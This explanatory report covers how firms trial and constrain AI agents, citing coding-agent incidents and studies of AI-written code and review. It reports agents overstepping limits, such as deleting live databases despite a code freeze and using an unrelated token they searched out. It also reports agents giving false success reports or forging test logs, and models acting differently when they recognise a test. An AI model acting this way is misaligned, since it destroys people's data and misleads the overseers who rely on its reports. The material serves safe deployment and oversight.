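Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a more basic mistake. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The dispute went to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted its assessment had been wrong and let the staff keep their jobs.

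The bank's case was weak even by its own estimate that the bot removed 2,000 calls a week. That is about nine calls a day for each of the 45 people, which would fill a working day only if each call lasted around 50 minutes. The bank also needed to count the work that remained.

Both firms kept using AI for customer service after reversing their decisions to rely on it so heavily, so neither reversal proves that AI cannot do the work. But each firm had cut staff, or planned to, before it knew how well the new arrangement worked.

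### How to design a trial

Suppose the online shop with 400 refund requests a day wants to know whether an agent can decide them alone. It should first run the agent beside its clerks. The agent records what it would do with each request, and the clerks make the real decision without seeing its answer. After four weeks the shop has 11,200 pairs of decisions and has risked no money on the agent's decisions. It should keep the clerks until the trial is over, because the agent is being compared with them and they will still be needed if it does badly.

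Four weeks will still contain few unusual cases. If one request in 1,000 involves a gift returned by someone other than the buyer, the shop will see only about 11. It can invent 300 more to test the agent. If the agent gets all 300 right, the shop can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such requests is below 1%, provided the invented cases resemble real ones. The arithmetic is the same as for the lender's rare failure.

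The shop should also pay testers to cheat the agent, and replace them when they run out of ideas. The testers should try false claims of authority, invented promises from other staff and simple persistence, all of which worked on Claudius. The shop should measure how much money they extract in a day, because counting the attempts the agent resists would treat the loss of a $5 voucher and the loss of the entire stock as equal failures.

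An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, presented as tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the task was part of a test. For the previous version, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. There is similar evidence from Anthropic's own audits of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts contained signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The audits give little indication of how much its behaviour changed, or in which direction. The shop can reduce the problem by using its normal instructions, mixing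 the invented cases in with real requests and checking whether the agent's decisions change after launch.

Customers never see the agent's decisions while it runs beside the clerks, so that test cannot show how they will respond to it. To find out, the shop has to let the agent decide a small, randomly chosen share of real requests, with a limit on what it can pay out. This stage should last long enough for old records to drop out of the agent's context window and for customers to learn how to exploit it, and it should include the busiest period for returns, such as the weeks after Christmas. If the shop changes the model or the instructions partway through, it should count later results separately. Otherwise, as with Project Vend, nobody can tell what caused an improvement.

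Throughout the trial, the shop should record the size of each loss and the hours staff spend correcting the agent, as well as its average error rate. For example, one agent might pay eight wrong refunds of $50 every day, while another makes no mistakes for 29 days and then pays $12,000 to one customer who has found a message that always gets a refund. Over 30 days both lose $12,000, an average of $400 a day. A limit on refunds per customer would prevent most of the second loss but almost none of the first, which calls for a more accurate agent. Before the trial starts, the shop should also write down the daily loss at which it will switch the agent off, because that figure is harder to agree on once people have spent months making the agent work.

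## Limiting what an agent may do

Once a trial has gone well, the shop can connect its refund agent to the real payment system. It could instruct the agent never to refund more than $200, and the model would usually comply. It could also set the payment system to reject any larger refund, which works whatever the model does. Users of coding agents have reported failures that show why an organisation needs limits that don't depend on the model following instructions.

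### What goes wrong in practice

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, screened 16,586 issue reports that users had filed publicly on GitHub about 13 AI coding models and tools. Three AI models narrowed the pool to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures in ordinary work, with no attacker involved. The reviewers rated 326 of these high or critical, and 170 involved data loss. The table shows the four main types, and one incident can belong to several.

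| Type of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 221 | Told only to add code, an agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start |
| Destructive operation | 134 | An agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code |
| Bypassed authorisation | 100 | An agent left the directory it was allowed to use and edited files elsewhere |
| False report of success | 86 | An agent claimed to have reversed a change that was still in place |

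The agent that changed the configuration file also claimed to have changed it back. In another 53 incidents, agents forged evidence such as test logs. The researchers call false reports "deception", but they mean only that the output was unsupported and make no claim about intent.

More than 65% of the failures arose while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. Both jobs require the agent to change things, whereas an agent that only explains code has few chances to break anything. Programmers may also use agents for these jobs more often than for others.

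None of this gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. If they completed 10 million, 547 failures would be about one in 18,000, and if 100,000, about one in 180. The number of failures is also uncertain, because some users never notice the damage and companies often deal with it privately. People who lose a day's work are also more likely to complain than people who lose a minute's, so the share of all failures that are severe may not be 60%.

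In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often four coding agents did something outside the user's request, using 500 harmless requests and about 7,500 runs. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. Across all the tasks, the three agents with permissive settings went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and model. The rate was 0.2% to 4.5% for the fourth, OpenHands, which asks before continuing. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the agent.

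The researchers built a trap into every task, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work. Explicitly stating what the agent could touch cut the rate from 17.1% to zero in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But many of the 221 broken constraints were equally explicit instructions, and an instruction can also drop out of the agent's context during a long session.

### Separate credentials and least privilege

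An agent uses credentials to access other systems, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password). Each agent should have its own credentials. If the refund agent uses a clerk's login, it can do everything the clerk can, the records list its actions under her name, and the shop can't cut it off without locking her out.

Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour disruption in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, relays the account four people gave the Financial Times. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon's staff treated the AI tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions. The engineers also did not get a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

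Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and that the event affected one tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The two sides disagree about blame, but on either account the agent had permissions it should not have had. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production.

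Separate credentials help only if each one is limited to what its task requires, a rule known as the principle of least privilege. A refund agent, for example, needs to read orders and issue refunds, but not to change a customer's bank details or delete an order.

A startup called PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its database in April 2026 because this control was missing. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into an error in a test environment, searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the live data with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

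The Daily WTF quotes Crane explaining that he had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account, and concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the narrower options obvious. One of those options limits a token to a single environment within a project. With a token for the test environment, the agent could have made the same bad decision without touching the live database.

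Removing an agent's permission to do something works better than banning particular commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, restrictions on an agent's built-in tools did not cover the general command line, so an agent that could not open a file with those tools could open it from the command line. Similarly, if a filter blocks the usual command for deleting a file, an agent can delete it with a line of Python. Network access needs similar limits, since AI laboratories' own test agents reached outside systems in 2026.

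### No write access to production by default

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

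The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the production database while doing development work. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this "should never be possible". Replit responded by automatically separating the development and production databases, so that an agent making the same mistake would destroy only test data. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

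An agent should therefore start with access to a test system and send its changes through the normal release process. Some jobs, however, need access to a live system. The refund agent has to change live records, and an engineer repairing an outage may want an agent's help on the failing system. In those cases, the organisation can grant access to one service and have that access expire automatically after a fixed period, such as an hour.

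### Why approval prompts weaken as they multiply

An agent should need a person's approval before taking an action that nobody can undo, such as permanently deleting records, publishing private data or sending money to a new account. Many tools require approval for far more actions than these, and users stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these percentages don't prove carelessness. Anthropic also reports a direct test of attention, in which a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was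 about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss because the stakes were low throughout, but testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the fall.

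At those rates, prompts offer little protection. Suppose an engineer sees 100 prompts a day for 250 days a year, and one in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. She will see 25 dangerous commands and stop about four if she catches 17% of them, or about one if she catches 5%.

People were overlooking permission requests before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from the early 2010s which found that few users pay attention to permission screens when installing software, and that people readily accept consent forms that look familiar. It adds that an agent's action may not itself contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a prompt may show a routine command to build a program, with no sign that a malicious component in the program will read the user's private keys.

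Practitioners who keep clicking "approve" may be acting from habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with their work, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The paper recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. An engineer learns much more from a warning that she is about to permanently delete the live bookings database than from a request to delete a volume with a long serial number.

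Having agents ask for approval less often, and about larger decisions, may also help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure safety, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Software can also check routine actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions that could do damage and blocks those it judges dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the second model so that the agent cannot persuade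 it to allow an action it should block.

Auto mode therefore seems better than a tired person but worse than a careful one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. If the checking model handles routine commands, the engineer might see two or three prompts a day instead of 100 and be more likely to read them.

### Spending limits

An agent can run up a bill without making a payment. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. Claude Code chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated some existing services, without warning the developer. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. A $50 spending limit on the project would have stopped the $375-a-month database after four days.

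Switching off a live service when it reaches a limit would cause an outage, so an alarm may be better. Besides a limit on refunds per customer, the refund agent needs a limit on the day's total, to contain a fault that overpays thousands of people by a few dollars each. The payment system should enforce both limits, so that a customer who persuades the agent to ignore an instruction still can't raise them.

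### Backups the agent cannot reach

Damage to files is often permanent. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell the outcome, the user could not fully recover the files in 40% and needed substantial work to recover them in another 29%.

PocketOS's backups seemed to vanish along with its database. Crane said they were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Abdelwahab says the deletion also applied to the backups and made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Railway recovered the data within days. It already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletion commands sent by programs took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those commands and to the backups.

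A backup protects against an agent only if none of the agent's credentials can delete or overwrite it. The shop can keep copies in a separate account that the agent has no token for. It also has to decide how often to make them, because a restored database lacks everything recorded since the last copy. If the shop makes 5,000 sales a day and backs up every night, a deletion just before the next backup loses the records of almost 5,000 sales.

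Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, which makes many restorations unnecessary. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three it did not, but the user could still reject the changes before they became final. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about as often as without the system and interrupted the user less. YoloFS works for files on one computer, but it can't undo an email or a payment that has already gone out.

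### A log and a stop switch

The organisation also needs an independent record of what the agent did, because the agent's own account is unreliable. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent reacted to the harm, 68% of the time it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% of the time it gave a false account. The payment system and the database should therefore write the log, and the agent should not have permission to edit it.

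A stop switch should revoke the agent's credentials. A message telling the agent to stop works only if the agent follows instructions, which the agent at Replit did not do. The staff on duty need to be able to use the switch without finding an engineer. Some stops should also happen automatically. Claude Code, for example, leaves auto mode and returns to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The shop could suspend its refund agent when losses reach the daily limit it wrote down before the trial.

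Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new errors. If the agent has sent a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, a clerk may pay the customer again, so staff should check the log for unfinished work before they take over. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for a person to stop it, so narrow permissions and delayed deletion matter more than a quick reaction.

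### Were these user errors?

Amazon told the Financial Times that the Kiro disruption was "user error, not AI error", and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. This is partly right, because in all three cases the agent had access it did not need, and narrower access would have prevented the loss.

But the broad access did no harm until the agent decided to delete something. Gizmodo replied to Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent made this one. One incident can't show that agents make such errors more often than engineers, who also delete live databases by mistake. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Settling the question would require the number of damaging errors per thousand production changes for agents and for engineers with the same access, but neither Amazon nor its critics gave those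 figures.

Calling these events user error also assumes that the user could have known better. Crane did not know what his token could do, and Railway has accepted part of the responsibility for that. Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed to 168 of their 290 reports, and that faults in the surrounding software, which is supposed to enforce the limits, contributed to 218.

Access that is safe for an employee may be unsafe for an agent. An engineer with permission to delete any database usually knows which one keeps the business running, and would hesitate to delete it. Abdelwahab points out that an agent often can't tell a production system from a test system, and that after a mistake it tends to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help.

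Replit, Railway and Amazon all responded to these incidents by changing their systems. A firm that treats such an incident purely as user error may retrain one engineer but leave every other engineer's agent with the same access.

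## Estimating how often AI-written code fails

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of things that could have failed. Suppose the online shop released 200 changes to its software last month and eight caused trouble. Its failure rate is 4% of changes. If those changes added 50,000 lines of code, the same eight failures come to 0.16 per 1,000 lines. Published figures on AI-written code differ partly because researchers and vendors count different things.

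| Measure | What the shop counts | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per change | Faults that anyone finds | Closer checking finds more faults, and larger changes have room for more |
| Incidents per change | Faults that disrupt the service | Firms disagree about what is serious enough to count |
| Revert rate | The share of changes that the team takes back out | Some teams patch a bad change instead |
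| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | Weaknesses an attacker could use | Scanning tools raise false alarms, and wordy code lowers the rate |
| Time to restore | Hours from the start of an incident to normal service | One long outage can dominate the average |

The shop also has to compare work of similar difficulty. Say its agents write 900 easy changes, of which nine fail, and 100 hard ones, of which ten fail. Its programmers write 200 easy changes, of which one fails, and 800 hard ones, of which 64 fail. Overall, 1.9% of the agents' changes fail and 6.5% of the programmers', yet the programmers' changes fail less often in both groups. Assigning tasks at random would avoid this problem. If that is impractical, the shop can record who or what wrote each change, grade its difficulty beforehand and follow every change for the same period, such as 90 days.

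### Coding sessions in real projects

Some of the best evidence comes from records of people using coding agents on their own projects. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, using a tool that tracks whether the person or the agent wrote each line. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote over 99% of the code the user saved to the project, which the researchers call vibe coding. That share more than doubled between February and September 2026.

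The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that looks for insecure patterns in code, before and after each saved change. The table shows the warnings per 1,000 added lines. The last column is the warnings introduced minus those fixed.

| Who wrote the code | Introduced | Fixed | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Person and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
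| The agent, over 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Vibe-coded changes introduced warnings at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only changes. In a program of 10,000 lines, that would mean about five warnings instead of one. On balance, code that people and agents wrote together was no worse than code that people wrote alone, so the extra risk seems to arise when the agent writes nearly all the code.

A Semgrep warning does not prove that code has a weakness an attacker could use, because the scanner flags some harmless code. It also misses many logic errors. The 3.8 figure rests on less code than the 41% might suggest. The rate for all code together was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, so vibe-coded lines can make up at most about 6% of the total, and a few careless projects could shift the result. People may also choose vibe coding more often for programs that trigger more warnings, such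 as quick web applications.

The developers had all agreed to share their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the repository of the company that makes the recording tool. Baumann and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to companies' private code. Users objected to or corrected the agent after about 46% of prompts, and vibe coders did so about as often as other users. The results therefore describe AI-written code, and the rate for AI-shipped code could differ. The sessions also mix several generations of models and include little work by the newest.

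### Stability across companies

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, studies whether teams that use more AI release software less reliably. One of its main measures is the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure in production. Since 2024 it has also measured rework, the share of releases that are unplanned fixes, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*.

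In 2024 DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in stability, TechTarget reports. Its 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). That survey linked AI use with more releases for the first time, but AI use was still linked with instability, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen*. DORA changed its scale between the two surveys, so they don't show whether the problem shrank. Both surveys predate the latest models, and the correlations they report may not be causal, because a company under pressure to release quickly might adopt more AI and also break more things.

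In the financial model from DORA's 2026 report on the return from AI, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). That is a fifth more failures per release, but a modelled figure is weaker evidence than a count of real failures.

A single company would struggle to detect such an increase. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% failure rate from a 6% one at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about 8,000 changes before adopting AI and 8,000 after. A team that makes 100 changes a week would need three years. Normal variation makes this harder. DX, which sells engineering analytics, reports that many organisations' change failure rates now swing by up to three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%.

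### Maintaining code over time

Most tests of coding agents score a change as soon as the agent finishes it. A hasty fix and a well-designed one may both pass, and the difference appears only when someone changes the program again.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) tested this with 100 tasks, each based on a period in the history of a real software project. The periods averaged 233 days. Two AI agents started from the old version of the code and had up to 20 rounds to reproduce what the later version could do. In each round, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote a short list of requirements, and the other changed the code to meet them. The researchers looked for regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

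A fairly low error rate per round could produce these results. If an agent has a 6.7% chance of breaking something in each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of completing 20 rounds without breaking anything is 0.933^20, or about 25%. To raise that to 50%, it would have to cut its chance of breaking something in each round to 3.4%.

The benchmark's main score, EvoScore, also rewards code that is easy to build on. The score is Σ *γⁱaᵢ* / Σ *γⁱ*, where *aᵢ* is the agent's progress toward the final version after round *i*, measured by the tests its code passes. Setting *γ* above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent's progress is 60% after the first round and 40% after the second, while another's is 40% and then 60%. Both average 50%, but with *γ* = 2 the first agent scores 47% and the second 53%. When Chen and colleagues raised *γ*, GPT and DeepSeek models fell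 in the ranking and Kimi and Qwen models rose.

The regression results compare models with one another, not with human programmers, who also break tests. The results date from March 2026, and newer models always outscored older ones from the same company, so today's models would probably do better.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compares how well agents do when they start from developers' code and when they start from code that agents have already changed. Its results suggest that ordinary tests, which start from developers' code, overstate what agents can sustain on their own. A newer benchmark, *Multi-step SWE* (2026), therefore has an agent take one program through 5 to 15 steps, each of which builds on the agent's earlier work. This overstatement matters most for a software factory, where agents keep adding to code that no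 person has read.

### Vendors' figures

Companies that sell tools for checking or managing code have published some of the most alarming figures. They have access to private code that academics seldom see, but they also benefit when customers worry about AI's mistakes.

The *AI Engineering Report 2026* by Faros, which sells engineering analytics, uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher, monthly incidents 57.9% higher and bugs per pull request 28.7% higher.

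These numbers are hard to reconcile. Pull requests merged per developer rose by only 16.2%. If team sizes stayed the same, 57.9% more incidents would mean about 36% more per pull request, far below the reported 242.7%. The figures may come from different sets of teams, or the way Faros combined the teams' results may explain part of the gap. For example, two teams might each merge 100 pull requests in both periods, with one going from one incident to six and the other from 20 to 18. Their percentage changes would average 245%, although total incidents would rise only from 21 to 24. If Faros averaged percentages in this way, teams that had almost no incidents at first could account for much of the increase.

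The average pull request also grew by 51.3%. Adjusted for size, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%, even though bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%. Incidents per line would still more than double. Faros acknowledges that it has not yet tested whether larger pull requests explain the problem. Because AI use rose over the two years, the comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as job cuts or better recording of incidents. The analysis dates from March 2026, and agents independently opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so it provides little evidence about the latest models or software factories.

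*The Velocity Trap* (2026), a blog post by an engineer, puts the rise in incidents per pull request at 23.5%, about a tenth of Faros's figure. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* gives a rise of 242% in its account of DORA's findings, but that number matches Faros's, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

Faros and DORA also disagree about who is at risk. Harvey and DeBellis report that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, which implies that good engineering practice offers some protection. Faros found the same deterioration in well-run organisations. It argues that surveys record how developers feel, while its own data come from the systems they use. That is a real advantage, but Faros has a commercial interest in promoting it because it sells analysis of such data.

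CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, examined 470 open-source pull requests in late 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those co-authored by AI as in those written by people alone. CodeRabbit counted the issues its own reviewer flagged, so the figure depends on what that reviewer detects. Many of those issues might never have reached users.

In 2025 Veracode, which sells security testing, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the results. Veracode chose tasks in which a known weakness could easily arise, so the 45% is a failure rate on risky tasks. It can be consistent with the 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines in SWE-chat, because most lines in an ordinary program have little to do with security. Veracode's and CodeRabbit's figures both predate the latest models.

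Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 engineering leaders, and 81% reported an incident linked to AI. The survey shows that these incidents are widespread, but not how often AI-written changes fail. A firm that releases 10,000 AI-written changes has an 81% chance of at least one such incident even if only one change in 6,000 causes one.

### What counts as an AI failure?

In March 2026 a series of outages hit Amazon's retail website. One lasted nearly six hours and stopped customers from completing purchases. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note did not identify the incidents. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval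 for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon replied that only one of the outages it had reviewed involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and said the newspaper had corrected some of its claims.

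*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) also relays a claim by the Financial Times, which had seen two versions of the note, that somebody deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Amazon may have been hiding a problem or correcting a mistake, and the deletion alone doesn't show which.

Much of the disagreement is about scope and definition. According to Roytburg, the original note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year, while Amazon's reply covered outages within about a week. An "AI-assisted change" may also contain no AI-written code. Last Week in AWS, an industry newsletter, mocked Amazon for treating bad advice as so different from bad code. The distinction still helps a firm decide what to fix, because testing AI-written code more thoroughly would not correct an outdated wiki.

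The Financial Times counted four severe incidents in one week. If those are the ones Amazon reviewed, AI played some part in one of them but wrote the faulty code in none. Four incidents are too few to show that AI-written code is safe. If AI wrote 30% of Amazon's changes and those changes failed as often as the rest, there would still be a 24% chance that people wrote the faulty code in all four. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that Amazon released no data that outsiders could use to analyse the causes.

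A company can avoid some of this confusion by recording separately, for each incident, who or what wrote the change, who approved it and whether an AI tool gave advice. To calculate a failure rate, it also needs the same records for changes that caused no trouble.

### Why failures can rise while the rate falls

Even with an accurate failure rate, estimating how many failures customers will encounter requires knowing how many changes are released. Suppose the shop's programmers used to release 100 changes a month, with six defects among them. After they start using agents, the rate falls by a third, to four defects per 100 changes, but the shop now releases 300 changes a month, so it has 12 defects instead of six. To keep the total at six, the rate would have to fall by two-thirds, to two per 100. In general, if the number of changes is multiplied by *k*, the defect rate has to fall to 1/*k*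 of its original level to keep the total constant.

The shop may still be better off if many of the extra changes repair old faults, as Anthropic's 800 fixes did, because those changes may remove more defects than they add. If the extra changes add features that few customers use, the shop has six more defects a month and little benefit from the changes.

The effect on customers also depends on how quickly the shop repairs each fault. If each of the original six defects disrupted the service for two hours, customers had 12 hours of disruption a month. With 12 defects, the shop has to restore service in an average of one hour to keep the total the same, and its programmers may now be repairing code that none of them wrote.

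## Reviewing code that AI writes faster than people read

When the online shop's agents raise its output from 100 changes a month to 300, there are 200 more to review. An agent can write a change in minutes, but a colleague still needs time to read it. If reviewers can't keep up, the shop can rush the reviews, leave some changes unread or hold changes back.

### What human review is for

Programmers review each other's code mainly to find defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published the first measurements of how well this works. He studied inspections, formal meetings in which a group went through a program line by line. Inspections of one IBM system found 38 defects per 1,000 lines, while unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, found eight, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). The comparison favours whichever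 check comes first, because a team can find a given defect only once, but 38 per 1,000 lines is still a large number.

Most teams now use a lighter form of review, in which one or two colleagues read a change in a review tool and leave comments. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft and sorted 570 review comments by subject. The programmers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only a small share of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about minor logic errors. Czerwonka and colleagues later concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs" of the deeper kind. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, cites their work in arguing that coding agents make human review unnecessary.

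Counting comments understates the value of review if a few comments matter a great deal. If one review in 200 stops an outage that would have cost $100,000, reviews are worth $500 each on average, even though 199 find nothing important. The value of a review also depends heavily on who does it. The 2020 paper cites research by Porter and colleagues, who found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they would find.

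Review also spreads knowledge, because it teaches people about parts of the program they did not write. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists other benefits, including shared ownership of the code and a record of why the team made its decisions.

Finally, an approval makes a second named person responsible for the change, so colleagues know whom to ask when it fails. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, and OWASP, a software-security organisation, both call for human review of every pull request, partly for this reason.

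### The arithmetic

Suppose eight developers each set aside five hours a week for review, and their team receives 60 pull requests a week. That allows 40 minutes for each one. If agents raise the number to 120, the team can spend 20 minutes on each, or spend 40 minutes on half of them and merge the rest unread. If the rest wait for review instead, the queue grows by 60 a week. After ten weeks it holds 600 pull requests, which would take the team another ten weeks to review even if no more arrived.

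A team's headcount can overstate how much code it can review. If only three of the eight members know the payment code well, the team has 15 hours a week of expert review for changes to it.

The developers could also double their review time to ten hours a week each. That would take another 40 hours in total, about one developer's full-time work, and might be worth it if the agents save more time than that. But people may already be near their limit. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spent six to ten hours a week on review.

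### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business-software company through such a surge. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

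The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading because the early adopters were already more productive. If one developer starts in March and her output rises by 30% while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18% (1.30 divided by 1.10). Researchers call this design staggered because people start in different months. It assumes that without AI her output would have changed as her colleagues' did.

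The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept growing as she used it more. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI had raised output by about 46% by April 2026, excluding the effect of company-wide changes. They are less sure of the exact size of the increase, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

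The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. If the team of eight went from 60 pull requests of 35 lines to 120 of 61 lines, the available reading time would fall from 69 seconds a line to 20.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The table applies the company's review percentages to its growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests before the order.

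| Pull requests | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 (89%) | 211 (68%) |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39 (39%) | 65 (21%) |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 (19%) | 260 (84%) |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 (11%) | 99 (32%) |

The company kept up with the surge by letting more pull requests skip human review. People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number with no human reviewer grew ninefold. About half of all pull requests were approved without a comment, both before and after the surge. Among those reviewed carefully enough to draw a comment from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours to complete in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

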